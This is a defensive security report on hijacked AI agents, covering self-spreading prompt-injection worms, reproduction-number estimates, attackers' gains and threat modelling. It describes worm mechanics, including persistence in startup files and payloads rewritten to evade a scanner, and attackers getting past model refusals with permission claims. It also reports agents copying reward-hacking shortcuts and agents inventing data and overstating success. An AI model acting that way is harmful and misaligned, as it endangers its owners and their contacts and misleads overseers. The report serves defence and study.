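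A targeted site can log the requests an AI service sends but can't see which user prompted them, and some services identify themselves less clearly than others. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) set up their own web pages, asked several AI services about them and logged the resulting requests. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers identified themselves by name and usually sent one request per question. xAI's fetcher presented itself as an ordinary browser on a Mac, sent a median of six requests per question and used addresses on more than a thousand networks. Most of a sample of 100 xAI requests did not come from hosting companies, so a site could easily mistake them for visits by people.

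Impostors also use the names of AI services. In early 2026, DataDome counted 7.9 million requests from clients impersonating ChatGPT's fetcher and 16.4 million from clients impersonating Meta's. A site owner should compare the source address with the ranges the provider publishes, or check the signature if the service signs its requests.

Many sites block AI services by name. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that 1,522 sites, 32% of those it examined, refused at least one. This stops fetchers that identify themselves, and the people using them, but not a service that looks like a browser. Instructions from sites also have little effect. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, only Anthropic's fetcher read robots.txt, and no service waited as long as an overloaded site specified before retrying. When a page redirected endlessly, OpenAI's fetcher followed one redirect and Anthropic's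 followed nine, while xAI's made between 57 and 77 requests.

A site can best protect itself from a request that carries an attack by fixing the flaw it targets and inspecting traffic from known AI services as strictly as any other. A flood of requests is harder to defend against, because the site or its hosting company still has to receive each request before refusing it. Only the AI provider can stop the flood at its source, but Flesch's experience suggests that a site under attack should not wait for the provider to reply. In the meantime, the site can limit requests from the provider's address ranges and keep the exact times, source addresses and requested pages, so that the provider can match them to what triggered its crawler.

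## Estimating whether a compromise will spread from agent to agent

An attacker who has hijacked one agent may be able to use it to hijack others. The attack is then a worm, which copies itself from agent to agent without further help from the attacker. Whether it keeps spreading depends on how many others each infected agent infects on average. If that number is below one, the worm tends to die out.

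For a worm made of text to spread, each agent it reaches has to accept the message as an instruction, store it somewhere it will read again, and pass it on with enough of the wording intact to work on the next agent. An agent can also forward the message immediately without storing it, but then it infects only the agents it reaches in that session.

### Morris II

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, described the first worm of this kind, Morris II, whose name refers to the Morris worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. They built it for mail assistants that store incoming messages in a database and search it for relevant text when drafting a reply. The worm spreads as follows:

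1. The attacker sends an email containing the worm, and the assistant stores it.
2. Later, somebody else writes to the same user, and the assistant retrieves the attacker's email while preparing an answer.
3. The retrieved text makes the model repeat the worm in its reply, along with private information from the user's other messages.
4. The recipient's assistant stores the reply, and the cycle can begin again.

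The worm spreads without anyone clicking on anything, but only after a new message leads the assistant to retrieve it. In another version, the worm travels in an image attachment and makes the assistant forward it immediately.

In this laboratory demonstration, the researchers wrote the mail application themselves, ran it on virtual machines on their laptops and filled it with their own emails. The experiment therefore showed that the cycle could work, but not that it would work in any commercial assistant. In a January 2025 revision, Cohen and colleagues added a filter that caught every worm message in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. At that rate, an office that handles 1,000 harmless messages a day would get about 15 false alarms.

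A later demonstration, AgentHopper, applied the idea to coding assistants. Brodt and colleagues note that it used code repositories both to persist and to spread.

### AgentWorm's success rate

The most detailed measurements come from AgentWorm. Zhang and colleagues ran it against an unmodified March 2026 version of OpenClaw, with several agents on one isolated machine and a simulated chat channel between them. They tested every combination of three routes, three payloads and five models, with 50 trials of each, for a total of 2,250. A trial counted as a success only if the target saved the worm in its startup file, ran the payload after a restart and then included the worm in its reply to an ordinary message.

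The attack succeeded in 63% of trials. The rate ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5, and the route also made a large difference:

| Route | What the infected agent sends | Success rate across five models | Average chain length (maximum five hops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | A link to a page the attacker controls | 51% | 4.1 |
| Skill marketplace | A recommendation to install a malicious skill | 82% | 4.8 |
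| Direct instruction | The text of the worm itself | 55% | 3.0 |

The payload mattered less. The worm succeeded in 69% of trials when its payload surveyed the host machine, 62% when it used up resources and 57% when it fetched new instructions from a web address. In 90 further trials, no agent removed the worm from a startup file during five restarts.

The 63% includes repeated attempts. An infected agent could talk to its target for up to eight turns and, if that failed, start again twice. On the first attempt, the average across the five models was 46%. The 82% marketplace figure may also be too high, because the researchers list pre-installed skill packages among the parts of the experiment they scripted, so the figure may leave out an agent's decision to install the skill.

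The worm also worked on Hermes Agent, a platform developed separately from OpenClaw. Hermes Agent's scanner blocked all three original payloads, but a version of the worm with payloads rewritten to get past the scanner succeeded in 57% of trials with Minimax-M2.5. With the same model, the marketplace route on OpenClaw succeeded in 91% of trials.

### Why text copies decay

The routes differ in chain length because they differ in what each agent has to reproduce. A link or skill name is short and points the next agent to a perfect copy stored elsewhere. With direct instruction, each model has to write out the worm itself, and models paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues saw a "Coordinator directive" become a "Peer suggestion" after a few hops, while the instructions for changing the startup file became vaguer. This happened even though the worm included an instruction for each infected agent to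 compare the target's copy with the original word by word.

In chains, direct instruction worked on 74% of hops. If that rate stayed constant, about one chain in five would complete five hops (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22). The marketplace route worked on 96% of hops, so about four chains in five would complete five hops under the same assumption. These experiments used Minimax-M2.5, the most compliant of the five models, by default, so chains among more resistant agents would probably be shorter.

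Paraphrasing can also change the instructions in a message while leaving it contagious. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues passed ideas along chains of up to ten agents whose conversations were wiped between meetings. Some ideas kept spreading just as well after losing most of their original content. For example, a message promoting AI supremacy gradually merged with the agents' standard instructions to be helpful. The ideas that survived best included an instruction to copy part of the text exactly. A harmless-looking message with an instruction to pass it on may therefore have started as something worse.

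Attackers can avoid the decay by restoring the text at each hop. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), the assistants were not directly connected, and the attack travelled only in documents that their users exchanged. An infected assistant kept an instruction to send each new document to an outside service run by the attacker, which inserted a clean copy of the attack. In larger simulations using GPT-5.6 Luna, the attack reached 60% to 80% of the assistants, with chains of up to eight hops. Strict limits on egress, the traffic leaving an organisation, prevent this restoration, so the assistants have to reproduce the text from memory.

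A worm that relies on a web page, a skill or an outside service is reproduced more accurately than one that copies its own text, but defenders can remove what it relies on. Taking down the page or skill stops new infections by that route, although agents already infected stay infected. A worm that copies its own text has no such central point, so defenders have to find it in each agent.

### What stopped AgentWorm

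Zhang and colleagues tested two controls that OpenClaw already includes. One, which restricts the commands an agent can run, blocked the payload in every trial, but the agents still saved the worm in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%. The researchers call such agents "asymptomatic carriers". An owner who looks only for harmful commands would miss them.

The other control is a sandbox, which runs the agent's tools in a temporary container. Changes to the startup file disappear with the container when the session ends. With the sandbox on, the worm did not persist, run or spread in any trial. This result depends on the sandbox's design rather than the model's judgement, so it should hold for other messages as long as nothing escapes from the container. However, the researchers tested for spread only in a fresh conversation, so an agent in a sandbox might still obey a hostile message and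 send it to others before its session ends.

Written warnings helped less. The strongest set, taken from configurations published by security-conscious users, told agents never to change their own files at the request of a message, web page or skill. It lowered the attack success rate from 65% to 37% across four models. When the warning failed, it was usually because the model read it in the same startup file as the worm, treated the two as equally authoritative and followed the more specific one.

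Papadopoulos and colleagues got a much better result from a brief warning about self-spreading ideas, which made agents almost immune. The messages in their study mostly had to persuade an agent to adopt a belief or goal, whereas AgentWorm was disguised as routine setup instructions. How well a warning works may therefore depend on the kind of message, which an owner cannot know in advance.

To find out whether owners use the built-in controls, Zhang and colleagues collected every OpenClaw configuration file they could find on GitHub in April 2026. Of the 82 they could read, none turned on the sandbox and three limited the commands the agent could run. Fifty-one required a login to reach the agent, but a login does not help against a worm that arrives in a conversation the agent has already joined. The sample is small, and only 14 of the 104 files collected came from active deployments. People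 who publish their configurations may also be less careful than those who keep them private. Even so, the absence of sandboxing suggests that owners should check the setting rather than assume it is on.

Convenience partly explains this. One user reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands and went back to a weaker setting.

### Spread between different platforms

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested whether a worm could cross from one agent platform to another. They ran three open-source platforms in isolation and withheld the names because the developers were still fixing the problems. Starting from a single message, the worm made three hops on each platform and three in a chain that crossed between platforms, without anyone adapting it. The agents needed only a shared messaging channel.

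The worm targeted files that agents reread on a schedule, such as OpenClaw's heartbeat file. After the next scheduled check, the agent posted the worm where other agents would read it. Zha and Wang conclude that the interval between checks largely determines how fast the worm spreads. In one test, the worm passed from an agent that could only write files and send messages to one that could run commands. The second agent then acted with its own, broader permissions.

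The evidence is weaker than AgentWorm's. Zha and Wang report 100% compliance from two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, but not the number of trials, and both models are old. They also optimised their messages to survive summarising and paraphrasing, but give no figures for the improvement. The study is good evidence that differences between platforms will not stop a worm, but it gives little basis for estimating how often one would get through.

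Their proposed defence, RTW-A, concentrates on the order of events. Writing hostile text to a file does no harm until an agent reads it back and acts on it:

W → R → A

Here W is the writing of untrusted text to a file or memory, R is a later reading that puts the text in front of the model, and A is a risky action such as sending a message or running a command. RTW-A breaks the sequence in four ways:

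- It locks the files that define the agent's identity and rules, so that only an administrator can change them.
- It labels files that contain untrusted text and refuses to load them while the agent can still take risky actions.
- It keeps new memories in a separate store until they pass fixed checks on their source, format and authority.
- After the agent reads outside material, it blocks risky actions or requires approval for them.

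Software outside the model enforces these rules, so the defence does not depend on the model recognising an attack. Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete the sequence, provided the software monitors every relevant read and action, its labels persist between sessions, it starts from files known to be clean and the model cannot remove a label itself. In tests on one of the three platforms, RTW-A blocked every attack they had demonstrated.

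They also say that normal work continued, but they do not measure how much of it needed approval. For the manufacturer's mail agent, every customer enquiry is outside material and every reply is a risky action, so a strict version of RTW-A would require a person to approve each reply before it is sent. An agent that mostly works on its owner's files would be interrupted much less.

### A worm that brings its own agent

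The worms described so far can spread only through other people's agents. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that carries its own agent program and attacks ordinary machines. Its model fits on a single graphics processor and is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it.

The worm scans the network, chooses a machine, looks for a weakness and works out how to exploit it. After gaining administrator rights, it copies itself to the machine and starts a new agent. Copies on machines without a graphics processor send their prompts to a model on an infected machine that has one. The worm does not use an account with an AI company, so no company can stop it by closing one.

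The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines running Linux, Windows and software for connected devices. On average, it identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. Only 44% of its attempts to exploit a machine succeeded, but new copies kept retrying the difficult machines. When the researchers supplied public advisories, the worm also exploited three weaknesses disclosed after its model's training had ended.

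An older worm such as WannaCry carries a fixed set of exploits, so patching the flaws they target stops it. An adaptive worm can look for another flaw when one is patched.

The test network was unusually easy to attack. Every machine had at least one planted weakness and could reach every other machine, and there was no antivirus or other active defence. The main runs used a shared pool of processors, so they did not test whether the worm could install its model on a captured machine. In a separate test, the worm completed a full installation in 22 of 32 attempts. Matsuoka considers the study stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden, because the researchers deliberately left out stealth.

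The worm also spread slowly. It needed about five days to reach half the network because each target took hundreds of requests to the model. This gives defenders more time than a conventional worm would, although faster models will shorten that time. Familiar measures still work, including segmenting the network, revoking stolen credentials and isolating infected machines.

Guan and colleagues' 62% and AgentWorm's 63% measure different things. The first is the share of a network infected after a week of repeated attempts, and the second is the chance of infecting one agent in one trial. The defences also differ, because protecting startup files doesn't help against a worm that brings its own agent, and patching the operating system doesn't help against one that persuades an agent to edit a file. An organisation with no AI agents can ignore text worms but is still exposed to adaptive ones.

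### Working out the reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An owner can make a rough estimate of the same kind for a text worm:

R = c × p

An infected agent infects R = c × p other agents on average, where c is the number of new peers it meets before somebody cleans it up and p is the chance that it infects each one. Each round of infections tends to be larger than the last if R is above 1, and smaller if R is below 1.

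Suppose an infected agent meets four new peers before clean-up and has a 0.63 chance of infecting each, which is AgentWorm's overall success rate. Then R = 4 × 0.63 = 2.52. One infected agent infects about 2.5 others, which infect about 6 more, which infect about 16 more. R is below 1 only if c, the number of new peers an infected agent meets before clean-up, is below 1 ÷ 0.63, or about 1.6. Papadopoulos and colleagues use the same threshold of 1/p contacts.

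The threshold also translates into a time limit for clean-up. If the agent meets two new peers a day, c = 4 corresponds to clean-up after two days, and keeping c below 1.6 requires clean-up within about 19 hours.

Other results from the AgentWorm trials give different values of p:

| Source of p | p | R when c = 4 | Spread dies out on average if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill marketplace route | 0.82 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
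| All trials | 0.63 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| First attempts only | 0.46 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model | 0.40 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Strongest written warnings, four models | 0.37 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Sandbox on | 0 | 0 | Any value |

With four peers, neither the most resistant model nor the strongest warnings bring R below 1. Halving the time to clean-up would bring it below 1 in both cases, because c would fall to 2.

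Using a trial success rate as p is an assumption that could be wrong in either direction. The trials took place in a quiet channel with default settings and no people watching. Zhang and colleagues expect a real worm to spread more slowly, because other messages would distract from it, some owners would have changed the defaults and somebody might notice the odd request. But the 63% leaves out asymptomatic carriers, which spread the worm without running its payload. Across the five models, infected agents passed the worm on in an average of 73% of trials, and using that figure would raise R to 2.9 in the example. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns against reading R directly from a benchmark and treats it as a quantity to estimate for each deployment.

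The value of c is usually even less certain. Zhang and colleagues project an outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents by assuming that each agent contacts five peers per interaction cycle. If owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, the model settles with 95% to 97% of agents infected. If they clean half, it settles at 37% to 58%. But if each agent contacts only one peer per cycle, cleaning half is enough to end the outbreak. The projection therefore depends heavily on the contact rate, which the researchers assumed rather than measured.

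An owner can get a better estimate of c from records. The relevant peers are agents that read what this agent writes, whether in messages, shared documents or code repositories. People do not count unless their own assistants read the material. Most of the manufacturer's customers may read their mail themselves, which would make c close to zero. The hijacked agent could still defraud them all, so a low R means only that the worm is unlikely to spread.

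Real networks depart from the formula in several ways:

- **Repeated contacts.** An agent that talks to the same three colleagues all week can infect at most three, however many messages it sends. Repeated contact may still raise p, since AgentWorm gained from second and third attempts.
- **Uneven contacts.** One agent that posts to a company-wide channel may reach hundreds of others, while most reach only a few. An average of 1.5 can hide a single agent capable of starting a large outbreak.
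- **Shared weaknesses.** Agents that use the same model and settings tend to fail in the same way. A worm that infects one may infect nearly all of them, then stop at a group that uses a different model.
- **Changing text.** If the worm is paraphrased at each hop, p may fall as it travels, and an outbreak that begins with R above 1 can fade.
- **Chance.** R is an average. With R at 0.9, one infected agent still leads to a total of ten infections on average, counting itself (1 ÷ (1 − 0.9)), so an outbreak that is dying out can do considerable damage first.

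The formula is most useful for comparing defensive measures. An owner who doesn't know whether p is 0.4 or 0.8 can still tell that halving the time until clean-up roughly halves R, if the agent meets new peers at a steady rate. The owner can also tell that a sandbox that prevents lasting infection reduces R more than a warning or a better model does.

### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

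Agents can also copy bad behaviour that nobody has told them to spread. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking a rule against cheating. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round.

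Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but it reached only 12% when planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. Cheating depended heavily on the task, since no agent cheated on a second problem.

All the agents in these networks used the same OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. In Vaid's smaller experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and reported the faulty test every time. The spread of cheating therefore depends on the model, much as AgentWorm's success did.

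These agents were not hijacked and do not count as attack infrastructure. The experiment showed them their neighbours' work, and the cheating code contained no instruction to pass it on. An investigator who finds the same forbidden shortcut in dozens of agents should therefore look for planted instructions before concluding that a worm is responsible. If there are none, the agents may have copied the shortcut from a shared record of earlier work. Marking it as rejected may not stop the copying, because in another of Vaid's experiments 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected. Vaid did not test whether deleting the cheat from the record would work.

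## Weighing what attackers gain from hijacked agents

Hijacking an agent is worth the trouble only if the agent offers an attacker something that the usual alternatives do not. Those alternatives are a cheap rented server, an ordinary botnet machine, a home-internet proxy (a service that relays traffic through a household's connection) and a stolen account (a password or token for someone's mailbox, cloud service or AI service).

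The table reflects judgement about typical cases rather than measurement, and individual cases can differ. A botnet machine inside a bank, for example, gives an attacker far more access than one in a home.

| | Hijacked agent | Rented server | Botnet machine | Home-internet proxy | Stolen account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The owner's connected services, files and tools | None at first | Whatever the machine's user can reach | None | Whatever the account allows |
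| Trusted origin | High: acts under the owner's accounts | Low: many sites distrust hosting companies' addresses | Moderate: a real home or office address | Moderate: a real home address | High, though a login from a new place may raise an alert |
| Computing cost | The owner pays | The attacker pays | The machine's owner pays | The attacker pays a fee and needs computers elsewhere | The account holder pays, if the account includes computing |
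| Anonymity | Good, unless the owner's records lead back to the attacker | Depends on how the attacker paid | Good | Good, unless the proxy company keeps records | Moderate: the service logs each login |
| Adaptability | High: works out the steps towards a goal | Depends on the attacker's software | Depends on the attacker's software | None: only carries traffic | Depends on the attacker |
| Reliability | Low | High | Moderate: machines go offline | Moderate: connections drop | High until someone revokes it |
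| Risk of exposure | High if the owner records prompts | Moderate: the provider may suspend it | Moderate: antivirus software may find the malware | Low to moderate | Moderate |

A stolen account is the closest alternative to a hijacked agent, giving the attacker similar access without an unpredictable model in between. But a hijacked agent may use a credential that the attacker cannot extract, and its requests come from the usual machine.

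### The evidence for each advantage

Much of the public evidence concerns agents that attackers ran themselves. It shows what an agent can do in an attack, but not what an attacker gains by hijacking someone else's agent.

Real attacks support the claim about **access**. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes SANDWORM_MODE, a campaign that used at least 19 npm packages with names resembling those of developer utilities and AI coding tools. The packages installed a rogue tool server on the developer's machine and used hidden instructions to make the developer's AI assistant collect login keys and cloud credentials and send them to the attacker. As in the Nx attack, the attacker's code was already on the machine and could probably have found many of the same keys without the assistant. The security company Sekoia also ran a decoy server for Flowise, a program for building agents, and one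 attacker both stole the server's credentials and tried to misuse its agent.

Real attacks also support the case for **trusted origin**, but the attackers used stolen tokens, as they did against Salesloft Drift's customers. Sophos summarises a similar breach that the cloud company Vercel disclosed in April 2026. An employee had connected an AI productivity tool, Context.ai, to a corporate Google account and granted it every permission. Attackers who compromised Context.ai obtained its tokens and used them to enter Vercel's internal systems. The evidence that an attacker can direct an agent to deceive its owner's contacts still comes from laboratory experiments.

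Victims' bills and honeypot captures show that attackers save on **computing cost**. The saving may be growing, since Google found that prices for stolen AI accounts on underground markets more than doubled in 2026, as reported in The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. In one intrusion, an attacker used a leaked GitHub token to set up AI services and powerful computers in the victim's cloud account. However, attackers can save the same way with a stolen account or an open model server, without hijacking an agent. Some work does not need a model. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 study by Cisco's Talos security researchers, describes an operator who logged in to file-sharing programs with default or weak passwords and had as many as 582 machines mining cryptocurrency at once.

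The argument about **anonymity** rests mostly on reasoning. According to Poireault, Symantec's researchers say an attacker who uses a stranger's model stays anonymous and avoids being banned by the AI provider. Their honeypot capture is consistent with this claim, but it does not show that a hijacked agent hides an attacker better than the alternatives. Attackers also have easier ways to hide. In a real intrusion in May 2026, Sysdig saw an attacker use Cloudflare Workers, a service for running small programs, to spread 12 requests over 11 internet addresses in 22 seconds. This defeated detection based on counting requests from each address.

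Real attacks provide evidence of **adaptability**, but again the attackers used their own agents. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* describes an operation that used Hermes Agent. When its first attempts failed, the agent searched for known vulnerabilities and chose more valuable ones to target. The evidence that hijacked agents can adapt comes from laboratory demonstrations such as Rehberger's.

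### Hiding in varied work

Unusual activity is easy to notice in a program with a narrow job. If a payroll server normally contacts three outside addresses, a fourth stands out on the day it appears. But a research agent might visit 200 new websites in a day, so an attacker's site would be one of 201. An analyst with time to check 20 of them at random would have about a 10% chance of finding it.

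The same applies to commands. A coding agent installs packages, runs scripts, opens connections and retries when something fails. Any of these actions might justify an alert on the payroll server, but if the coding agent triggered an alert each time it did one, whoever had to read the alerts would soon be overwhelmed.

The case for this advantage rests on reasoning rather than on measurements of how often hijacked agents escape notice. Darktrace, which sells software for detecting unusual behaviour, argues in *Security After Signatures* that trusted tools and agent-like systems can take dangerous actions that look legitimate.

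Detections of attackers' own agents are weak evidence that hijacked agents would also be noticed. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, found that attackers' autonomous agents used standard tools but left distinct traces. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* describes an agent's attack as "loud" and says existing detections caught it. These agents were intruders, without the established routine of an owner's agent that already browses the web and runs commands every day. The manufacturer's mail agent is easier to monitor than such an agent because it has only a few kinds of task, and sending notices of changed bank details is not one of them.

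### What it costs the attacker

Refusals hinder attackers less than an owner might hope. In most of the cases Talos examined, attackers got past a model's safeguards with simple claims, such as owning the target or having permission to test it. When a model refused to help one Spanish-speaking operator attack apps on the messaging service Telegram, the operator switched to a model without such restrictions. The operator's agent later copied one app's database of more than 1,300 users.

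An attacker who hijacks an agent usually cannot switch models so easily, because the owner chooses the model. Refusals may therefore hinder hijackers more than the Talos cases suggest, although an attacker who can edit the agent's settings may be able to get around them.

Attackers lose some of the time that agents save because they have to check the agents' claims. In the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code, the model sometimes invented data and credentials or overstated its success (AI Magazine, 2026). Sophos saw a similar problem in an operation it calls STAC6994, in which about a dozen agents developed and tested ways to get past security software. The agents claimed almost complete success in their documentation, but the evidence did not fully support this.

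Persistence does not guarantee results either. In the Hermes campaign, the attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets, partly by hand. Unit 42 could confirm only three successes, though there may have been others it could not see.

A hijacked agent is less predictable for an attacker than a rented server, whose settings the attacker controls. Instructions can become garbled as one agent passes them to another. The owner may also turn on a sandbox, require approval for commands, change the model or switch the agent off, all without suspecting an attack.

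The attacker's plans may also end up in someone else's records, as they did when Sysdig captured an attack program through the model server that the program was using. Talos drew much of its evidence from prompt logs that attackers had left on machines. A hijacked agent's prompt logs may be stored where the attacker cannot reach or erase them.

### How much the attacker's skill still matters

Talos concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI can add. Four of its cases show where less experienced operators ran into difficulty:

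| Operator | Skill, as Talos judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Builder of a tool for flooding websites with traffic | Little understanding of programming | Got a basic tool, then had to keep arguing with the model to fix it; seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs |
| Bulk-mail operator | Strong on email, novice to intermediate as a developer | Built a platform for tens of millions of records, but the mail's sender signatures failed throughout the period Talos could see |
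| Credential thief using a publicly known web flaw | Novice to intermediate as a developer, intermediate as an operator | Listed 9,180 hosts as targets and collected data from 54 |
| Security tester, possibly with permission for some of the work | Junior to intermediate | Had AI try about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login |

The people behind Hephaestus, an attack toolkit, got much further. They divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents and wrote 15 playbooks, each for one stage of an attack. The toolkit could go from researching a victim to securing lasting access without human help, and its operators broke into a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia. No single agent had the whole plan, and the instructions used neutral wording. Talos found little or no sign that the models refused. The operators were skilled at dividing an attack into tasks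 that a model would accept and carry out correctly.

These cases show only roughly how much skill matters. Talos judged skill partly from the same files that showed the results, so a successful operator was likely to look more skilled. The sample also favours attackers who left their files where researchers could find them, and more careful ones may have done better. Most of the operators used their own AI tools. Someone steering a hijacked agent has less control over the model and its settings, so skill probably matters at least as much in that case.

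### The dispute over novelty

Sceptics can point out that the attacks are mostly familiar. Symantec found no new technique in the agent its honeypot captured. Sophos says that AI speeds up familiar operations and that evidence of entirely new attack types is "limited rather than absent". It draws on its incident investigations and data from more than 625,000 customer organisations. Attackers still have to get in, move through the network and take data out, and defenders can observe each of these steps. Some criminal forum users are sceptical too and prefer to rely on human skill.

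Anthropic reached a compatible conclusion in a June 2026 analysis of attackers who misused its models. It gave the 2025 espionage campaign its highest risk score, 100, although the campaign used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers did. The campaign stood out because of the software around the model, which let an agent link the stages of the attack.

There is at least one partial exception. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) reports that Google had for the first time identified a criminal using a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a flaw before the software's maker has a fix. The finding comes from the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Sophos's general assessment can still be right, because exploiting a new flaw is not in itself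 a new type of attack.

The reply to the sceptics is that an attack can become more dangerous without using new techniques. If an agent can combine known techniques with little effort from the attacker, more people can try them, and defenders have less time to respond. Symantec makes this argument about its captured agent, but no one can tell from the captured instructions alone whether a less skilled person would have succeeded with them.

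Symantec's *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* provides better evidence, from a real intrusion in September 2026. On 22 September the attackers typed commands by hand on a web server, made spelling mistakes and ran the same blocked program five times in about 20 minutes. The next day they submitted around 50 long scripts with no typing errors, some with comments that read like a model's reasoning. Within about 10 minutes of first querying the retailer's network-monitoring software, they used one of its components to run commands on a second server. None of the techniques was new. Symantec believes a person was passing results to an AI tool and pasting its answers back.

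This is not a clean comparison of the same attackers with and without AI. They had another day to learn about the network, and similar scripts had appeared on three of its database servers on 18 September, before the hand-typed commands. Symantec also linked the intrusion to two earlier ones, in July and August, that showed no sign of AI, so the attackers may already have had some experience. The case shows AI helping attackers past an obstacle, but it is not evidence that AI can turn novices into capable intruders.

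Other cases support the claim about speed. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team describes an intrusion that took less than 10 hours, in which the attacker's agents mapped the victim's systems, searched its code and took the master keys to its cloud AI services. The attacker needed no new zero-day exploit. CyberInsider reports that another attacker used several agents to build and launch a large credential theft in under six hours. In the STAC6994 operation, agents cut weeks of development to days, and the operator later deployed ransomware. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that agentic threat activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

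The evidence therefore supports the reply on speed, and it shows that AI lets people build tools they could not have written alone. The evidence that unskilled attackers can run successful campaigns is weaker, as Talos's cases show. Most of the evidence also concerns attackers using their own AI tools, which doesn't require hijacking anyone's agent, so the main reason to hijack one is still the access that comes with it.

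Sophos warns that investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI, so there are probably more AI-assisted attacks than the known cases. The unidentified attacks could involve new methods as well as familiar ones.

### The agents an attacker would value most

An agent's value to an attacker depends on its access, how easily outsiders can put text in front of it, and how closely anyone supervises it. Even an agent with wide access is hard to exploit if it never reads outside material and a person approves each action. The ranking below is a judgement based on all three factors:

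| Rank | Agent | Access | Outside content | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coding agent in an automated build system | Private code, secrets and often the right to publish software | Public packages, bug reports and proposed changes | Often runs with nobody watching |
| 2 | Supplier's agent connected to many customers' systems | Tokens for many organisations | Messages from website visitors | Customers cannot see all of the supplier's logs |
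| 3 | Always-on personal agent, such as OpenClaw | One person's mail, files and command line | Email, web pages and third-party skills | Works on a schedule, sometimes with approvals turned off |
| 4 | Mail or support agent, such as the manufacturer's | A mailbox and perhaps customer records | Every incoming message | Sends routine replies without review |
| 5 | Web research agent with no accounts | Little beyond its own machine | Any page it visits | Often weak |
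| 6 | Internal payments agent | Very sensitive | Almost none | A person approves each payment |

The supplier's agent may hold access to more organisations than the coding agent does, but an attacker usually has to break into the supplier to get all the tokens. A malicious bug report may be enough to reach the coding agent. Sophos advises any organisation with a development team to treat attacks on AI development tools as its "top and immediate risk".

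Weak supervision appears to be common. In a survey by Saviynt and Cybersecurity Insiders that Sophos cites, 71% of large enterprises had agents with access to core business systems, but only 16% governed that access effectively. An agent's rank can also change with its settings. If the manufacturer let its mail agent run commands to process attachments, the agent would be about as attractive to attackers as the personal agents in third place.

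## Building the threat model and limiting what a hijacked agent can reach

A threat model is a written account of what an attacker could do with a system and whom that would harm. For an AI agent, the most important part is its outward reach, meaning the outside systems and people a hijacked agent could affect. An owner can work this out before any attack and choose controls that reduce it.

Suppose the manufacturer with the mail agent also runs a support agent for the 40 partner companies that sell and repair its machines. All 40 have connected their purchasing systems to a shared ordering network. When a partner emails about a delivery, the agent reads the message, finds the order, corrects the details in the partner's system and sends a reply. A single access token that never expires lets the agent read and change orders for all 40 partners.

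### The procedure

In May 2026, six security agencies from five countries published joint guidance, ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with the US agencies CISA and NSA, the UK's NCSC, and the Canadian and New Zealand cyber security centres. They recommend threat modelling before an organisation deploys an agent, using public lists of risks such as MITRE ATLAS and those of OWASP, a non-profit body that publishes guidance on software security. These lists help an owner think of possible attacks, but the owner still has to work out where a particular agent's access leads. The following six steps are one way to do so:

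1. **List the agents and model servers.** Include test systems, agents that staff run on their own computers, and suppliers' agents that hold access to the organisation's accounts, as Drift did. The manufacturer has a support agent, a mail agent, a payroll agent and a LiteLLM gateway that connects all three to a paid model.

2. **Record what untrusted material each one reads.** For each source, ask who could put text there. Anyone who knows the support address can write to the support agent. It also reads attachments, old emails that a search brings up, and the notes field in each order, which the partner's staff fill in. For the gateway, ask who can send it requests.

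3. **List its credentials and tools.** Write down everything each credential allows, even if the agent never uses it. The support agent mostly corrects delivery addresses, but its token also lets it cancel orders and read prices. Include credentials that the agent could find for itself. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, warns that keys and tokens often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs.

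4. **Draw the paths to outside parties.** Draw a line from the agent through each tool or credential to the outsiders it can affect, and write their number at the end. The support agent's token leads to 40 purchasing systems, and its outgoing mail leads to anyone with an email address. If a partner has its own agent that reads the replies, continue the line to whatever that agent can reach. A model server's line has no fixed end, because a stranger's agent could use its answers against any target.

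5. **Assume that an attacker has hijacked the agent.** Do not count on the model to refuse. For each line, write down the worst thing an attacker could do with the tools and credentials already there. For a model server, assume that a stranger is using it.

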